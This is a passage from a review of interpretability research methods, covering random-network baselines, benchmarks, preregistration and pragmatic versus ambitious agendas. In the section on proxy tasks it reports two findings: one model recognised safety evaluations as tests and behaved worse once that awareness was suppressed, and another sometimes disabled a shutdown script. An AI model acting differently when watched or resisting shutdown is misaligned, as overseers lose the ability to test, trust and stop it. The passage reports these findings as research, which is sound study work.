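ROME, HINT and FastV could have included the experiments that later undermined their design choices, since these needed little more than the original methods with different layers, image regions or tokens. Researchers have proposed several practices that would make such checks routine. They vary a good deal in the effort they require, and most test only one of the three claims behind a method.

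### Testing against random networks

The dead salmon seemed to show brain activity because the analysis didn't correct for the number of statistical tests. A brain scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tests each one. With the usual threshold of 0.05, about one test in 20 looks significant even when there is nothing to find. The salmon's apparent activity disappears after the correction.

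That correction doesn't help when a probe is well above chance on a network with random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing a trained network with random networks instead of with chance. A researcher picks a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network and for $B$ randomised copies. The p-value is

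$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04.

Méloux and colleagues applied this test to BERT, using 100 random copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The test measures what training has added, so the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, much of which is already in the vector for each word and survives a pass through random layers.

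They also tested whether Pythia-160M represents where places are. A probe on the starting vectors of place names predicted latitude and longitude with an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing these vectors through random layers lowered the $R^2$ to about 0.38, while the trained model's last layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. Training therefore improved the score, but by far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

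The test takes little compute. Some versions, such as shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations, need at most one pass through the model. Twenty random copies are enough to reach significance at 0.05, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21.

This practice would have caught the problem with readable SAE features, and Heap and colleagues found it this way. It would have missed the problems with HINT and SCR because both use plain gradients, which passed the randomisation tests for saliency maps. It would also have missed the problems with causal tracing and FastV, where a heuristic can describe the trained model correctly and still be a poor guide to what to change.

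Méloux and colleagues give an example of another error that the test cannot detect. A model copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the model still works, so A seems to be the mechanism. Switching off A gives equally good evidence for B. The researcher can settle the question by setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The model then outputs 1, which it would not do if only B mattered. Real networks contain many such redundant routes, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

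Brain imaging is an only partly encouraging precedent. The salmon study contributed to a wider reconsideration of the field's methods. But a 2016 study found that widely used procedures still produced too many false positives, and a 2020 study found that research groups given the same data and question reached different results.

### Trivial baselines as a condition of publication

The same formula can test a design assumption if random choices replace the random networks. In the study of particle collisions, eight of 200 random sets of attention heads did at least as well as the selected set, which gives a p-value of 9/201, or about 0.045. The study of misleading words in pictures used one random draw per test set, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/2 and no result could have been significant.

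Reviewers could require this comparison with a random choice whenever a method uses a heuristic to choose layers, weights, tokens or image regions. It tests whether the heuristic contributes to the method's performance, whereas the comparison with prompting and fine-tuning that Orgad and colleagues want tests whether the whole method is worth using. A rule would also be fairer than leaving the decision to each author, since an author who volunteers the baseline may have to give up an appealing explanation that competitors who skip it can still offer.

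The compute needed for repeated random draws depends on whether the method involves training. FastV requires no training, and a full benchmark run with it on LLaVA-NeXT-7B took 18 minutes, so 20 random draws would take about six hours. HINT needs a new training run for every draw, so a small laboratory may have enough compute for only a few.

A random baseline would have exposed the problems with FastV, HINT, SCR and several heuristics for unlearning. It would also have shown that ROME did almost as well at most other layers. It would not have exposed the problem with ITI, because the heads ITI chose clearly beat random heads until Wang and Veitch trained the edit. Amnesic probing did compare INLP with random deletions, but that comparison could not reveal damage to correlated properties.

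### Stating the assumptions

In their audits, Lin and Liu found no paper with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They want conferences to add such a section to their submission checklists. Under their protocol, researchers make clear in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. They then list each assumption, with the reasons and evidence for it. They either test each core assumption, show how the results would change if it were false, or name a finding that would count against it. They also discuss what would happen to their conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

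Lin and Liu apply the protocol to the 2023 GPT-2 circuit for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The claim that this circuit explains the model's behaviour assumes that the circuit includes every route by which the model arrives at "Mary", that patching does not open a parallel route, and that the difference between the scores for the two names captures the behaviour. The protocol would have required tests of the first two assumptions.

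Writing down the assumptions takes little effort, and most of the work is in testing them. For probes combined with deletion, Lin and Liu list the assumption that a change in behaviour reflects the concept under study. This assumption failed when INLP also deleted correlated properties, so the protocol might have prompted someone to check it. For SAEs, they list the assumption that the features are the model's own.

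The protocol would probably have missed the cases in which only the design assumption failed, because it covers causal claims about a model, not engineering decisions based on them. FastV's designers could have complied in full without trying random tokens. Authors can also avoid the protocol by describing their results without causal language. Even when a problem is stated, people may not act on it, as EasyEdit's default layers showed.

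Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become empty checklists. They propose giving reviewers a template for each method and guidance on telling substantive assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. Templates may also make boilerplate easier to write, however. Requiring authors to test an assumption, or to name a finding that would count against it, offers better protection because these are harder to copy from another paper. Lin and Liu cite econometrics as a precedent, since researchers there routinely state such assumptions. Lin and Liu don't measure how much this practice improved the field's conclusions, and they acknowledge that it did not end disputes about causes.

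### Models with known workings

Researchers can test a heuristic more directly on a model whose mechanism is already known. The tool Tracr translates short programs into transformer weights, so the program is the correct account of the model. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that these models are quite unlike trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition.

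Gupta and colleagues therefore trained more realistic networks to follow known programs. They assigned each step of a program to particular attention heads or MLP layers. During training, they ran the network on one input but replaced the activations for one step with those from another input. They made the same replacement in the program and penalised the network if the two outputs differed.

This training procedure, which others had developed, never intervenes on parts of the network that have no assigned step, so those parts can still do some of the computation. Gupta and colleagues therefore also replace activations in those parts and penalise any change in the output. Their collection has 86 models, most of which took one to eight hours to train on a single graphics processor.

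A test of five circuit-finding methods on 16 of these models and a larger one clearly separated two methods that an earlier comparison had not (p ≈ 0.0004). Another popular method, edge attribution patching, did poorly, but a version that used integrated gradients was among the best.

The main objection is that such models may not be representative. Normal training doesn't guarantee that a network learns the expected algorithm, but forcing it to learn that algorithm may make it unlike a normal network. Gupta and colleagues tested the resemblance by removing the parts that a circuit-finding method had rejected. Their models lost accuracy in a pattern closer to that of normally trained models than Tracr's models did. However, each model performs only one task and so has too few features to show superposition, which makes the collection unsuitable for testing SAEs.

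Researchers got some of the best evidence on unlearning by planting knowledge in a known place. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial activations to show that SAEs can miss most of the true features. A known circuit would have helped much less with ROME, where the design assumption was at fault.

### Shared benchmarks and their noise

Researchers who choose their own tests can easily choose ones that suit their method. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common set of tests, with four tasks and five models, one of which is a network with a known circuit. It compares methods on data that their developers can't see. For one task, this hidden data contains names that don't appear in the public data.

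One of the benchmark's two parts tests methods for finding circuits. It replaces the activations outside a proposed circuit $C$ with those from an altered input. If $m$ measures how strongly a model prefers one answer to another, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

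If $m$ is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything replaced and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. A method could look good because its developers picked a convenient circuit size, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They report the area under the curve, which is larger when a method finds parts that help with the task. They also report the area between the curve and 1, which is smallest when the circuit behaves like the full model, including the effects of any parts that make its answers worse.

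The other part tests ways of finding a particular variable inside a vector. SAE features did no better than the vector's own entries, while a method trained on labelled examples did best. The benchmark exposed this weakness of SAEs because it included the vector's own entries as a baseline.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) instead mainly compares SAEs with each other. It evaluated more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, taking one to two hours per SAE, and found that better scores on the usual training measures did not reliably lead to better practical performance. Simpler methods outperform SAEs on several of the tasks, which were kept for coverage. Someone who looked only at the SAE ranking could therefore see steady progress without learning that another approach works better on those tasks.

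Benchmarks rest on assumptions of their own. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench's measures five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The last column below gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise:

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
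| Quality of descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with 1 feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Removing a misleading correlation, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Damaging one probe but not others, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The smallest reliable difference for the measure in the last row is almost as large as its average score. When the last two measures used 500 features, their scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also trained four similar kinds of SAE three times each. On nine measures, a different kind scored best in each of the three rounds, so a developer who trained each kind once would have chosen largely by chance.

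The most reliable measure, in the first row, comes from the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, who had found SAE probes to be of little use. SAEBench added this measure after its original publication. A negative result thus improved a shared test, which is some of the clearest evidence here that criticism can change practice.

### Predictions fixed in advance

Psychology went through a similar crisis when many published results failed to replicate. Its reforms included preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the results, and registered reports, which a journal accepts based on the plan. Méloux and colleagues recommend preregistration for interpretability too. They list these reforms but give no measure of how well they worked.

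In interpretability research, Zavattari and colleagues made similar commitments before their fine-tuning experiments. But preregistration helps only if researchers choose the right prediction. For causal tracing, a prediction about averages would have come true even though one about individual facts would have failed.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretive claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor", and a neuron that is active whenever it does so. If every doctor in the training data is a man, the neuron could represent doctors or men. Only the first reading would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Both readings can hold up under repeated analysis, but they lead to different predictions for new sentences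 about women who are doctors or men who are not.

They rate four families of methods on these standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks that must base their answers on concepts that experts have labelled. The ratings are judgements, and the one for attention seems too harsh, since Jain and Wallace tested a prediction about attention and found it false on several tasks.

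### Replication and negative results

Simply repeating an experiment would have exposed few of the problems in the six cases. Shrestha and colleagues reproduced the gains of HINT and SCR, but learned something new only because they also tried the wrong image regions. The most useful replication repeats the result and then removes the factor that is supposed to explain it. This takes little more work than an ordinary replication when the original code is public.

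Failed attempts are useful to others only if someone publishes them, but researchers have little reason to. Gao (2025) describes a related problem in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The strictest measures available give every current method a score of zero, so researchers use weaker ones, and nobody wants to write a paper whose results look no more impressive than older ones. Gao proposes that the field value rigour more highly. Workshops or journals that accept negative results would be one way to do that, but only if employers and reviewers also gave credit for the work.

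When Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly explained why it had moved away from SAEs, one reader thanked the team and said that most people "pivot quietly". If that is true, other groups may spend months rediscovering the same failure.

### Early tests on proxy tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the DeepMind team stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. The team now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI and looks for a proxy task, an objective test on current models that indicates progress towards that goal. It tries simple methods such as prompting first and aims to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working.

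Nanda and colleagues think their 2024 SAE research would have gone faster this way. They mostly tried to reduce reconstruction error without knowing how low it needed to be. They learned more from testing SAE probes on new kinds of data. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody was looking for. According to *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability that year.

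Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better at this than ordinary steering.

This result also depends on an interpretive claim. Nanda and colleagues note that the direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment. If so, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt that this happened but think it is worth checking. One way to check would be to compare the effect with that of subtracting other directions of the same size.

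Starting with simple methods can make an interpretability tool unnecessary. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Proxy tasks exposed the weakness of SAEs, and trying simple methods first might have led someone to adjust MEMIT's learning rate before adding elaborate constraints. But HINT and ROME did well on the tasks their designers chose, so a proxy task alone would not have revealed that the explanations behind them were wrong. Méloux and colleagues warn that a test of usefulness can still produce spurious findings, which they call "dead salmons", if it lacks a random comparison.

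The strategy also has a weakness that preregistration would reduce. For exploratory projects, Nanda and colleagues allow researchers to choose the proxy task after they have found something interesting. A team that tries enough tasks will eventually find one that seems to confirm its idea, just as running enough statistical tests will eventually produce a false positive. Testing the idea on a new task, chosen before anyone has seen the results, would give better evidence.

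### The case for ambitious basic research

Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues that the field should continue trying to understand networks fully, because developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. Gao compares these developers to someone who fixes broken software by changing settings until the fault goes away.

Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress in basic research. One test is to replace a model's activations with those predicted from an explanation and measure how much performance falls. The GPT-2 circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though only in models trained to be easier to interpret.

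A reader replied that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even approximate explanations are hard to trust because models can compensate for damage. The pragmatic side has critics too. One reader doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their discoveries would be useful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the concern that researchers who try to improve both understanding and task scores will neglect understanding in favor of the scores. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think that too many already do. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two, arguing that each side has an important insight but misses something.

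The six cases partly support both sides. A team that cared only about benchmark scores would have had no reason to investigate HINT, and would never have learned that the human attention maps were unnecessary. But wanting deep understanding doesn't guarantee that anyone will test the first explanation that seems to work. The superposition hypothesis came from basic research and shaped years of work before anyone re-examined the circuit that had inspired it.

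### A protocol for building on an interpretive result

Before building a method on an interpretive result, a researcher can combine those of these practices that take the least effort. The steps below use FastV as the example because all the tests run on an existing model without training.

1. Write down the three claims separately. For FastV, the interpretive claim is that the image tokens with the most attention matter most to the answer. The design assumption is that keeping those tokens works better than keeping others. The performance claim is that the model stays accurate with fewer tokens.
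2. Before running anything, decide what result would make you drop the heuristic. FastV's designers could have agreed to stop ranking tokens by attention if it did no better than random choice with 75% of the tokens removed.
3. Compare the heuristic with about 20 random choices and one simple alternative, such as averaging neighbouring tokens, and put equal effort into tuning each. Attention would have needed to beat all 20 random draws for a p-value below 0.05. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, it lost to random choice.
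4. Look at separate tasks and examples as well as the average. A map of the tokens that FastV kept would have revealed its position bias.
5. Correct any obvious flaw and run the comparison again, as Wen and colleagues did with the windowed version of FastV.
6. Repeat the test in the hardest conditions in which you expect people to use the method. For FastV, this means removing nearly nine tenths of the image tokens.
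7. Publish the comparison, and claim only what it supports. FastV's designers could still have reported their good results at mild settings, but they would have had no reason to tell others to choose tokens by attention.
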